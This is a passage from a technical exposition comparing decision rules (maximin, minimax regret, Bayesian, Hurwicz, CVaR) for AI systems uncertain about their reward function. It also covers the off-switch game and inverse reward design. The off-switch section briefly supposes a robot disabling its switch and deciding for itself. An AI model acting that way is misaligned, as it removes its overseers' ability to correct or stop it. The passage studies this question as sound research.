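The designer could also choose a policy at random. If she runs A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, her expected regret is $3(1-q)$ under $r_1$ and $4q+(1-q)=1+3q$ under $r_2$. Both equal 2 when $q=1/3$. This mixture has an expected value of 8 under $r_1$ and 2 under $r_2$, and no other mixture of the three policies has a lower maximum regret.

Cui gives a general formula for two options. Suppose the first option's advantage over the second lies between $L<0$ and $U>0$. Choosing the first option with probability

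$$q^*=\frac{U}{U-L}$$

limits the expected regret to $-LU/(U-L)$, which is always less than the maximum regret of either option alone. If A and B were the only policies, A's advantage would range from −3 to 3. The designer would choose each half the time, and her maximum regret would fall from 3 to 1.5.

This guarantee is an average over draws. If the draw selects A, the regret is still 4 if $r_2$ is right, so the draw does little for a designer who cares how badly the app could actually turn out. Manski avoids this problem by dividing a population among treatments instead of drawing one treatment for everyone. If the app showed A to a third of its readers and B to the rest, the average value across readers would be 8 or 2, depending on which reward function was right. Dividing the readers also spreads the risk between two errors, giving people A when B is better and giving them B when A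 is better. Manski shows that, with two treatments, minimax regret always divides the population if either treatment could be better.

The other rules treat mixing differently. A mixture's Bayesian expected value is an average of its policies' expected values, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Mixing doesn't improve the maximin result here because no policy is worth more than 4 under $r_2$, and C already achieves that. It can help when policies do badly under different reward functions. Suppose the only choices are A and a new policy D, which shows in-depth reporting and is worth (0, 10). Each has a worst case of 0, but tossing a coin between them has an expected value of 5 under both reward functions. Hurwicz's rule can rank the same coin toss below both policies. With $\alpha=0.75$, A and D each score 7.5 and the coin toss scores 5, although it always leads to one of the two.

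### Sensitivity to zero and scale

All these calculations assume that a score of 4 under $r_1$ means the same as a score of 4 under $r_2$. But human choices often don't determine the zero point or scale of a reward function.

The next table changes only the $r_2$ column, first by adding 10 to every original value and then by multiplying every original value by 10. Neither change affects which policy is best under $r_2$. The rules choose among unmixed policies.

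| Rule | Original table | $r_2$ plus 10 | $r_2$ times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-optimisation of $r_1$ | A | A | A |
| Bayesian, probability 0.6 on $r_1$ | A | A | C |
| Maximin | C | A | B |
| Minimax regret | B | B | C |
| Hurwicz, $\alpha=0.4$ | B | A | C |

Adding 10 to every value under $r_2$ makes policies A, B and C worth (10, 10), (7, 13) and (4, 14). Each policy now does at least as well under $r_2$ as under $r_1$, so the maximin choice depends only on the $r_1$ values and switches from C, the best policy for $r_2$, to A, the best policy for $r_1$. Each policy's regret stays the same, because the best value under $r_2$ also rises by 10. The Bayesian choice doesn't change either, because every policy's average rises by 4.

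Potential shaping, the ordinary way of rewriting a reward function described earlier, can produce such a shift because it changes every policy's value from a given starting state by the same amount. Giving that state a potential of −10 under $r_2$ adds 10 to every entry in the $r_2$ column. A designer who wants only the best policy for $r_2$ can use either version, but maximin leads to different policies depending on which one she uses.

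Multiplying $r_2$ by 10 makes the policies worth (10, 0), (7, 30) and (4, 40). Their largest regrets become 40, 10 and 6, so minimax regret now selects C. The Bayesian rule also selects C, because multiplying $r_2$ by 10 affects its ranking of the policies in the same way as raising the probability of $r_2$ from 0.4 to about 0.87. Knowing that $r_1$ has a 60% chance of being right is therefore not enough to choose a policy. The choice also depends on the scale used to compare $r_1$ and $r_2$.

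### Choosing a normalisation

Any rule that compares values across reward functions needs a normalisation, a convention for making those values comparable. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule need a common zero and a common scale, while minimax regret and Bayesian expected value need only the common scale.

One way to set the zero point of each reward function is to give its best available policy a value of zero. Each policy's value is then minus its regret, so maximin selects B, as minimax regret does. Manski observes that the two rules agree when the best achievable welfare is the same in every state. Another way is to give the worst available policy a value of zero. The policies' values are then (6, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4), and maximin again selects B, because B is 3 better than the worst policy under both reward functions.

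The designer could instead give the current policy a value of zero and measure improvements from there. Maximin then keeps the current policy unless another is better under every reward function. If the app now runs A, B or C, it stays with that policy. A medical version in Cui's list of rules keeps the standard treatment unless the lowest estimate of the new treatment's benefit is positive. Favouring the current policy makes sense when changing course is dangerous, but it makes the decision depend on whatever the organisation happened to do before.

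For the scale, an obvious convention is to give the worst available policy 0 and the best available policy 1 under each reward function.

| Policy | $r_1$, rescaled | $r_2$, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

After the rescaling, minimax regret and maximin both select B, and a Bayesian who assigns probability 0.6 to $r_1$ is indifferent between A and B. Adding a constant to $r_2$ or multiplying it by 10 no longer affects these choices, because the rescaling cancels the change.

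A serious weakness of this convention is that the endpoints depend on the list of policies. If someone adds a faulty policy worth (−90, 0), the range of $r_1$ grows from 6 points to 100, even though A dominates the new policy and no sensible designer would choose it. On the new scale, the maximum regrets of B and C become 0.25 and 0.06, so minimax regret switches from B to C. Without the rescaling, the faulty policy would have had no effect, because a dominated policy can't raise the best value available under any reward function.

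The designer can avoid this by fixing two reference outcomes, for example by assigning 0 to shutting the app down and 1 to some specified good result under both reward functions, whatever policies are available. This assumes that the gap between those two outcomes matters equally whichever reward function is right. Money could be the unit instead, as in Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask annotators what they would pay for a better response, but then a dollar has to be worth the same under both reward functions. Proportional regret, which divides each regret by the best achievable value, doesn't depend on the scale of either reward function, but it needs a meaningful zero.

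The designer still has to make this judgement if she leaves the numbers as the training software produced them, since that is also a normalisation. If $r_2$ describes readers who would be seriously harmed by being uninformed, its larger scale is a reason to protect them. But the scale is not evidence of what is at stake if it came from an arbitrary setting in a fitting procedure.

### Menu dependence

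Now suppose we add D, the in-depth reporting policy worth (0, 10), to the original three. This raises the best value under $r_2$ from 4 to 10, so every other policy's regret under $r_2$ rises by 6.

| Policy | Regret under $r_1$ | Regret under $r_2$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Among unmixed policies, minimax regret switches from B to C, although nothing about B or C has changed and the designer doesn't choose D. The other rules keep their original choices. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in 1954 and considered it very serious. He argued that adding an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the rest, a principle known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

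Randomisation weakens this example but doesn't remove the objection. A coin toss between A and D is worth (5, 5), which beats C under both reward functions, so a designer who could randomise would never choose C. She would also be using D, so D would no longer be irrelevant. But if A and B are the only policies, minimax regret gives each a probability of one half, and adding C shifts these probabilities to one third and two thirds, even though C itself gets a probability of zero.

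Comparing policies two at a time keeps the other available policies from affecting each comparison, but with three or more reward functions the comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three policies are worth (0, 2, 3), (3, 0, 2) and (2, 3, 0) under three reward functions. The second beats the first because its greatest advantage is 3 and its greatest disadvantage is 2. For the same reason, the third beats the second and the first beats the third, so there is no best choice.

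Manski judges a violation of independence by whether it lowers welfare, not as a fault in itself, and points out that minimax regret never leads to a dominated policy when its solution is unique. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued against judging a decision rule by such axioms without considering the context. In Manski's view, maximum regret measures how far a decision could fall short of the best achievable. D is relevant by that measure because adding it to the menu raises the most a designer could lose by being wrong about $r_2$ from 4 to 10.

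This defence explains why the measure changes, but not why the designer should prefer C. When D is added, C is still only 1 better than B under $r_2$ and 3 worse under $r_1$. Anyone who controls the list of options can also influence the decision by adding one they expect the designer to reject. In reinforcement learning, the options are usually all the policies the system could follow, so it is harder to add one deliberately, but the choice can still change when the system gains an ability it never uses.

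Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, interprets these violations differently. He treats a failure of independence as the behavioural sign that someone perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities. Someone with a fixed prior would rank B and C the same way whether or not D was available, so no fixed prior can explain the choices of a person whose ranking changes.

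### The axioms behind the rules

Theorists can compare decision rules by listing properties that a good rule should have and working out which rules have them, rather than by testing the rules on examples. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared decision criteria this way. Hurwicz did the same for his own rule. He took his axioms from a discussion paper by Chernoff, according to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020).

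The independence axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory is especially useful for telling maximin from minimax regret. Under this axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option. Suppose the designer chooses among A, B and C and then tosses a coin. On heads the app runs her choice, and on tails it runs D whatever she chose. Her choice matters only on heads, so the coin gives her no reason to change it. The average values are now (5, 5) for A, (3.5, 6.5) for B and (2, 7) for C. Maximin switches from C to A, while minimax regret still selects B because the coin halves every regret.

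These values are half those in the table with 10 added to $r_2$. Maximin therefore violates the axiom for the same reason that it depends on where a reward function's zero lies. *Statistical decisions under ambiguity* (Stoye, 2011) shows that the choice of minimax regret over maximin depends on this independence axiom.

The four rules that consider more than one reward function divide as follows, with the Bayesian's prior held fixed.

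| Property | Bayesian | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a constant to one reward function never changes the choice | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adding an option that isn't chosen never changes the choice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A coin toss between two best options is also best | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A theorem from the 1950s shows why no rule without probabilities has the other three properties. If a rule has all three, always gives an answer, never selects a dominated option, doesn't depend on how the options are labelled, and meets one further mild condition, then every choice it makes is best under some fixed prior. Someone who rejects priors must therefore give up at least one of these properties. The theorem doesn't determine which prior to use, and a rule with a bad prior can satisfy every axiom.

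The axiomatic support for maximin depends on the values possible under each reward function. Puppe and Schlag (2006) find that maximin is the only rule that satisfies Milnor's axioms if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a rule that ignores those low-payoff states also satisfies the axioms. Suppose every value under $r_2$ falls by 100, so that A, B and C are worth −100, −97 and −96 there. Maximin then depends only on the values under $r_2$ and selects C, but a rule that ignores $r_2$ and selects A also satisfies the axioms.

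The three rules that don't use probabilities (maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule) also ignore how many reward functions favor a policy. Suppose there are 100 candidate reward functions. One policy is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the other 99, and a second policy has the opposite values. All three rules rate the two policies as equally good. This seems absurd if the candidates are separate possibilities of roughly equal weight, but sensible if a programmer produced the 99 by splitting one reward function into slight variations, because the split adds no evidence about what people want.

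### What the rules are for

Defenders of the Bayesian rule often cite Savage's 1954 theorem, which shows that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some prior. Such axioms test whether choices are consistent across many hypothetical problems. Manski replies that a designer faces one actual problem and wants to do well in it. Consistency doesn't help much if the prior is badly wrong. But when a Bayesian has good grounds for a prior, the rule has a clear practical advantage because it gives likely reward functions more influence than unlikely ones.

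Wald thought maximin generally reasonable when a prior doesn't exist or is unknown. It gives the designer a guarantee, in this case that the app will be worth at least 4. It suits contests in which an opponent deliberately picks the worst case, but here $r_2$ is no more likely to be the true reward function just because it is worse for the app. Hurwicz's rule is for people who find maximin too pessimistic but have no probabilities to offer. They have to choose $\alpha$ instead, and one way is to ask which guaranteed value they would accept in place of an option that could be worth 0 or 1. If they would accept 0.4, their $\alpha$ is 0.4.

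Manski values minimax regret because a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best available whichever reward function is right. Regret measures what the designer loses by not knowing the objective and excludes losses that nobody could have avoided. If every value under $r_2$ falls by 100, the rule still selects B because the fall affects all policies equally.

Whether B or C is better in that case depends on what the numbers represent. C is worth one point more than B if $r_2$ is right and three points less if $r_1$ is right. A defender of maximin can argue that one point matters more when the outcome is already terrible. If the values are utilities that already reflect this, the argument counts it twice. If they are raw scores from a reward model, nobody has checked that moving from −97 to −96 matters as much as moving from 4 to 5. Chernoff raised the same doubt about regret,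 asking why a fall from 5 to 3 should be as regrettable as a fall from 11 to 9. In decision theory, the values are taken as given, and Dominitz and Manski note that the theory does not rank any of these rules as more intelligent than the others.

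## Can a probability distribution over preferences solve the problem?

A designer can assign a probability to each candidate reward function instead of choosing one. If the system learns nothing more about the reward before it acts, and the designer wants the highest expected value, only the probability-weighted average of the reward functions matters. The resulting policy is the same as if the system had treated that average as the one true reward function.

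### The average reward

The proof is short. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy and the environment determine this number, whichever reward function is right. A policy's value is therefore $V_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and averaging over reward functions gives

$$\sum_r p(r)\,V_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\Big[\sum_r p(r)\,r(s,a)\Big]=V_{\bar r}(\pi),$$

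where $\bar r$ is the average reward function. Wang and colleagues state the same result for language models.

In the engine example, if a designer gives reward functions A and B equal probability, the average rewards are 0.62 for keeping a low-mileage engine, −0.88 for replacing it, 0.25 for keeping a high-mileage engine and −0.45 for replacing it. The best plan for these averages is never to replace the engine. A designer who was certain that these averages were the true rewards would choose the same plan.

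The average can still be a better target than any single candidate. In the news app example, if $r_1$ has a probability of 0.4, the average leads to policy B, which is not the best policy under either $r_1$ or $r_2$. But a system that maximises the average will ask questions or avoid an unlikely disaster only when doing so raises the average payoff. The same is true of a language model trained on the mean score of several reward models.

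Using the full distribution over preferences, rather than just its average, can change how a system behaves if the system may learn more before committing to a decision, or if the designer cares about bad outcomes as well as the average outcome.

### Deferring to a person

In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward function, but the machine doesn't know what that function is. The person's behaviour is therefore evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a small game of this kind. A robot can take an action of unknown value $U$, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

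Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth $0.7\times10-0.3\times20=1$ on average. If the robot waits and the person knows what the action is worth, she allows it when it is worth 10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −20, so waiting is worth $0.7\times10=7$ on average. A robot that replaced its uncertainty with the average would treat the action as certainly worth 1 and would calculate no benefit from waiting.

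Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative. The advantage depends on her decision being related to $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would have no advantage over the better of the other two options.

People make mistakes, so the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against theirs. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $7-13e$ in the example, which is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than 46% of the time. If the robot were instead 95% sure that the action was worth 10, it would wait only if she were wrong less than about 10% of the time. In the original model, people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and the robot's belief about $U$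 follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The gain from waiting is then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\,P(\text{allow}\mid U)}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\,P(\text{overrule}).$$

The derivative measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value. The last term is the loss from letting her overrule the robot's best guess if her decisions were unrelated to that value. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler's decision would reveal little. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

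Making the robot as uncertain as possible makes it less useful, even though it may seem safer. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors simulated customers with varying preferences and found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

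The model also assumes that waiting does not reduce the value of the outcome and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. In the numerical example, acting immediately would be better if waiting reduced that value by more than 6. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

Asking people also fails if they would give the same answer whichever candidate was right. People who judge an engine one period at a time would oppose replacing it at high mileage under both A and B. A robot that asked them would not learn which was right, and if A were right, they would stop it from making the correct decision.

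### Building one weighting into a model

New information about preferences is useful only if the system can still act on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* examines what developers lose when they train a model on one fixed weighting of several criteria, such as helpfulness and caution, and later learn that users want a different weighting.

Suppose a detailed answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for caution, while a guarded answer scores 0.2 and 1.0. Half of the users put 80% of the weight on helpfulness, and the other half put 80% on caution. A model trained so strongly that it gives only detailed answers scores 0.84 for the first group and 0.36 for the second, or 0.60 on average. Training on the average weights doesn't help, because both answers then score 0.60. A system that learned each user's weights before choosing an answer would score 0.84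 for everyone.

The analysis calls this kind of loss a "capability tax" and proves that it is positive whenever the alternative weighting has a different best answer and the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original, is weak enough. A stronger penalty preserves more variety, which limits the loss.

The comparison favours the flexible system by assuming that it sees the correct weights, has every answer available and chooses among them at no cost. In practice, generating and comparing many answers takes time and computing power. People may also use flexible tools badly. In one study cited in the analysis, many radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. If the objective is stable and the reward model measures it correctly, building that objective into the system cannot reduce expected quality. If nobody will ever learn more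 about the weights, a designer who cares only about expected value can do no better than train on their average.

### A written reward as evidence

A designer can also use a distribution to make a system cautious in situations that the evidence doesn't cover. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to reward functions that people write by hand. They treat the written function $\tilde r$ as evidence about the true one $r^*$, on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

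$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,V_{r^*}(\tilde\pi)\big).$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the behaviour that $\tilde r$ would produce in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives a distribution over $r^*$. An exact calculation would require comparing $\tilde r$ with every reward function the designer could have written, and solving a planning problem for each. One approximation instead treats the behaviour that $\tilde r$ produces as if it were $\beta$ human demonstrations.

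The main test is a grid called Lavaland. The designer expects only dirt, grass and a target, but the test maps also contain lava, which covers 5% of the ground. Every possible reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training maps, so the robot can't infer from the written reward whether lava is good or bad. If the prior treats positive and negative rewards for lava symmetrically, the average reward for lava is zero, and a robot that maximises the average may drive straight through it. To avoid this, the robot instead draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward over the sample.

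With this method, the robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also avoided cells that looked like the target to one sensor but not to another. In a harder version, the robot received 50 measurements of each cell, none of which directly identified lava. The method still helped, although every robot did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three familiar types. These results show the method can work in a small simulated world. The designers were simulated too, so the experiments don't test whether real people make the kinds of mistakes the model assumes.

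Planning for the worst case again requires choosing a zero point, because shifting the features by a constant can change what the robot chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results by giving the average features of the training environment a value of zero, but they expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been good, such as a pot of gold. And the method offers little protection if no reward function with substantial prior probability comes close to the true one.

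### Conditional value at risk

Planning for the worst sampled reward function gives that function complete control, however improbable it is. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a compromise for systems that learn from demonstrations. They use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst part of a distribution. With $\alpha=0.9$, a policy's CVaR is its average value over the worst 10% of the probability. A formula that works for any distribution is

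$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma-X)\big]\Big).$$

Here $X$ is the policy's value, which is uncertain because the reward function is uncertain. The best $\sigma$ is roughly the cut-off for the worst 10%, known as the value at risk. That cut-off doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, and finding the policy that maximises it is computationally intractable in general. CVaR includes those outcomes and is easier to optimise.

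Their method, BROIL, maximises a mixture of the average and the CVaR:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[V_R(\pi)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[V_R(\pi)].$$

In the news app example, suppose that $r_1$ has a probability of 0.6 and that $\alpha=0.9$. No policy does better under $r_2$ than under $r_1$, so the worst 10% contains only cases in which $r_2$ is right, and each policy's CVaR is its value under $r_2$.

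| Weight on the average, $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.4 | 4 | A |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.2 | 4 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | C |

Unlike maximin, CVaR accounts for how likely each reward function is. If $r_2$ had a probability of only 5%, it would make up half of the worst 10%. A and B would each have a CVaR of 5 and C would have 4, whereas maximin would still select C.

The right $\lambda$ depends on the application. Brown and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, while a vacuuming robot can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. Too much caution also causes problems, such as a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

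When the environment is known and has finitely many states and actions, a linear program finds the best policy efficiently. The method can also measure performance relative to the demonstrator by subtracting the value of the demonstrator's policy under each reward function. The subtraction cancels any constant added to one of the functions. Without it, CVaR depends on where each function's zero is set, as maximin does.

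*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to continuous environments whose dynamics are unknown. Its algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the results under every sampled reward function and finds the $\sigma$ that maximises the CVaR formula. It then adjusts the policy to improve its average value across the reward functions, giving extra weight to those under which its value is at or below $\sigma$. This needs more computation than ordinary training but no more interaction with the environment.

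Both groups report that changing the settings produced behaviour ranging from risk-neutral to cautious, and that their methods outperformed existing ones. Javed and colleagues found significant improvements when a few demonstrations left the reward ambiguous. But a system can guard only against reward functions in its posterior. The probabilities also need a justification, because they determine which of those functions count as the worst 10%.

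### Why data may not settle the prior

Bayes' rule gives the relative odds of two reward functions after observing data $D$:

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The survey answers in the engine example are equally likely under A and B, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds never change. The best plan is to replace a high-mileage engine if the probability of A is above about 57%, and to keep it otherwise. Two designers who start with probabilities of 50% and 60% for A will therefore still disagree about the plan after ten million answers.

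This is the basis of Manski's objection to relying on a prior under partial identification. Dominitz and Manski, writing about missing data, say that researchers often have little credible basis for choosing a prior. A Bayesian calculation produces a definite answer anyway, which can hide how much of it came from the prior. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, make the same mathematical point about economic models. Data can revise beliefs about the quantities they identify, but not how a researcher divides probability among the possibilities that remain once those quantities are known.

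Assigning equal probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because a prior that is uniform for one quantity can be informative about another. Suppose a designer knows only that news matters between 1 and 10 times as much to readers as entertainment. If she treats every ratio in that range as equally likely, the chance that news matters more than 5.5 times as much is 50%. If she instead measures the importance of entertainment relative to news, and treats every value from 0.1 to 1 as equally likely, that same chance is 9%.

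Bayesians can reply that people often know something useful that the data don't contain. In the engine example, someone who knows that newer engines are worth more can choose a prior that makes B unlikely without ruling it out. Giacomini and colleagues give an example from labour economics, where earlier studies suggested a prior with a 90% probability that the elasticity of labour supply (how strongly employment responds to wages) lies between 0.1 and 2.2. A rule that considers every prior over the feasible set ignores such evidence, and gives a prior that puts all its weight on one extreme possibility the same standing as a more sensible one.

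This reply is convincing when the prior comes from relevant evidence, such as the preferences of similar people or what the designer knows about the task. It is much weaker when a programmer chose the prior to make the calculation easy. In both cases the designer should report how much the prior would have to change to change the decision. Someone who is 90% sure of A can recommend replacing the engine with some confidence, while someone who is 60% sure is close to the point where the recommendation reverses.

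### Sets of priors

A designer who has some knowledge but doesn't trust an exact probability can use a set of priors. Giacomini and her co-authors start with a benchmark prior $p^*$ and include every prior $p$ that satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)\le \rho,$$

where the radius $\rho$ reflects how little they trust the benchmark. They then choose the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst prior in the set. Using several priors often raises the question of how to update them, but here every prior in the set fits the data equally well, so the standard ways of updating give the same result.

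In the news app example, suppose the benchmark gives $r_1$ a probability of 0.6. A radius of 0.08 allows any probability from about 0.40 to 0.79. The worst prior for each policy is the one that gives $r_1$ its lowest probability, because no policy does better under $r_2$ than under $r_1$. At a probability of 0.40, A and C are each worth 4 and B is worth 4.6, so the designer chooses B.

| Radius $\rho$ | Choice |
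|---|---|
| Below about 0.02 | A, as under the benchmark alone |
| About 0.02 to 0.25 | B |
| Above about 0.25 | C, as under maximin |

The designer still has to choose the radius, which the data can't determine. Giacomini and her co-authors suggest working backwards from a quantity that is easier to judge. A designer who is confident only that $r_1$ has a probability between 0.4 and 0.75 could use the smallest radius that covers that range, which is again about 0.08. If she can't rule out any probability, the set includes every prior, and the method becomes maximin over the feasible set.

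## When does it make sense to plan for the worst case?

Maximin treats the choice of a policy as a game against an imaginary opponent. The designer picks a policy, and the opponent replies with whichever reward function in the feasible set gives that policy its lowest value. If both sides may randomise, the order of play doesn't matter, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem:

$$\max_{\psi}\min_{p}\sum_r p(r)V_r(\psi)=\min_{p}\max_{\psi}\sum_r p(r)V_r(\psi).$$

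Here $\psi$ is a mixture of policies and $p$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. A maximin designer therefore acts like a Bayesian who uses the opponent's choice of prior. In the news app example with all four policies, A (10, 0), B (7, 3), C (4, 4) and D (0, 10), the opponent gives $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal probability, so no policy has an average reward above 5. The coin toss between A and D described earlier guarantees exactly 5. The opponent's prior depends only on the payoffs, so it would still give each reward function probability one half even if other evidence made $r_1$ 99% likely.

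Adding reward functions to the feasible set can only lower a policy's worst case or leave it unchanged. Suppose the designer can't tell whether a reward function $r$ is right or its reverse, $-r$. A policy worth 8 under one is worth −8 under the other, so no policy has a worst case above zero. Switching the system off, if that is worth zero under both, is then a maximin choice. If every policy could turn out arbitrarily badly, the maximin rule can't distinguish between them.

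Even with limits on the set, the maximin plan may depend on how the designer chose them. In the engine example, the survey leaves the overall level of the payoffs open. Suppose the designer assumes that the payoff from replacing an engine is between −5 and 5 at each mileage. The worst case is −5 at both mileages, and the maximin plan is to replace high-mileage engines, as under reward function A. If she instead puts the same limits on the payoff from keeping an engine, the worst case is −5 for keeping at both mileages. Running a low-mileage engine is then no better than running a high-mileage one, so the maximin plan is to never replace an engine.

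### When maximin ignores the data

Savage complained in 1951 that maximin was too pessimistic to learn from evidence. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general version of this complaint. A policy maker decides what share of a population to move from a current policy to a new one, after seeing noisy data. Let $W(0,\theta)$ be welfare if everyone stays on the current policy and $W(1,\theta)$ welfare if everyone moves, where $\theta$ is the unknown state of the world. Keeping the current policy whatever the data show is maximin-optimal under these conditions:

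- If the policy maker divides the population, welfare is the corresponding weighted average of $W(0,\theta)$ and $W(1,\theta)$.
- In at least one possible state, the new policy is no better than the current one.
- The current policy's worst case is as low among those states as among all states:

$$\inf_{\theta}W(0,\theta)=\inf_{\theta:\,W(1,\theta)\le W(0,\theta)}W(0,\theta).$$

The theorem holds because, in a state where the new policy is no better, no decision rule can beat keeping the current policy. Every rule's worst-case welfare is therefore at most the current policy's lowest welfare across those states. By the last condition, that is also the current policy's lowest welfare overall, and the policy maker can guarantee it by never changing the policy. Montiel Olea and his co-authors state the theorem for normally distributed data, but this argument requires neither normality nor partial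 identification.

The last condition always holds when the current policy's welfare is known. Suppose the news app runs C, worth 4 under both reward functions, and the designer is considering B, worth 7 under $r_1$ and 3 under $r_2$. A survey identifies the right reward function 99% of the time. If she switches to B only when the survey indicates $r_1$, she can expect 6.97 under $r_1$ and 3.99 under $r_2$. Under maximin, she would reject this plan because 3.99 is less than 4, giving up an expected gain of almost 3 under $r_1$ to avoid an expected loss of 0.01 under $r_2$.

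The condition fails if the app currently runs A and B is the alternative. A's worst case, 0, occurs under $r_2$, where B is better, so maximin switches to B. The theorem therefore applies only when the new policy would do no better in the current policy's worst case. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both policies could be arbitrarily bad, typically every decision rule is maximin-optimal, including sensible ones.

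### Minimax regret in the same problems

Minimax regret does use the survey. The maximum regret is 0.03 if the system switches to B when the survey indicates $r_1$, compared with 3 if it ignores the survey.

Minimax regret becomes less decisive when the data cannot identify the better option. Montiel Olea and colleagues give the example of a country considering a new policy whose effect has been estimated only in other countries. The country assumes that its own effect differs by at most $k$ from the effect in the most similar of those countries, where the estimate has standard error $\sigma$. If $k$ is below about $1.25\sigma$, the unique minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. Above that level, a simple cut-off is no longer optimal. Infinitely many rules minimize maximum regret, and the known ones hedge by giving the policy to part of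 the population.

Figures based on an earlier empirical study give $k=18.75$ and $\sigma=3.9$. One optimal rule linearly increases the share of people who get the policy, from 0% at $Y=-18.75$ to 100% at $Y=18.75$. Another follows a smooth curve that never reaches 0% or 100%. When the estimate is $Y=20$, the linear rule gives the policy to everyone, the curved rule gives it to about 92% of people, and maximin gives it to nobody, as it does at every estimate.

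The proof that there are many solutions requires more assumptions than the maximin theorem does. The possible states must form a convex set that is symmetric around zero, the effects must be linear in the state, and the identification problem must be large relative to sampling error. Discarding dominated rules doesn't narrow the choice, because under partial identification with normal data no rule dominates any other. Montiel Olea and his co-authors suggest choosing the optimal rule that randomises over the narrowest range of estimates. Here that is the straight-line rule, which hedges only when the range from $Y-k$ to $Y+k$ includes zero.

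### Learning from a demonstrator

A designer can make maximin less extreme by measuring each policy's gain over a trusted baseline instead of its raw value. A reward function under which every policy is terrible then has no special influence, because the baseline is terrible too. The best guaranteed gain can't be negative, since the baseline's gain over itself is always zero. The baseline can be the current policy, as in the earlier discussion of normalisation, but a skilled person's behaviour is often better because it reflects what people want.

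Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a car, the features might be speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

$$R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s).$$

The designer knows the features $\phi$ but not the weights $w$. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the vector of average discounted feature totals under policy $\pi$. The policy's value is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so a system that matches the demonstrator's totals also matches their value, whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guarantees $|V(\pi)-V(\pi_E)|\le\varepsilon$ with high probability, where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The system therefore does almost as well as the demonstrator, but it can't do much better, even when the demonstrator performs badly.

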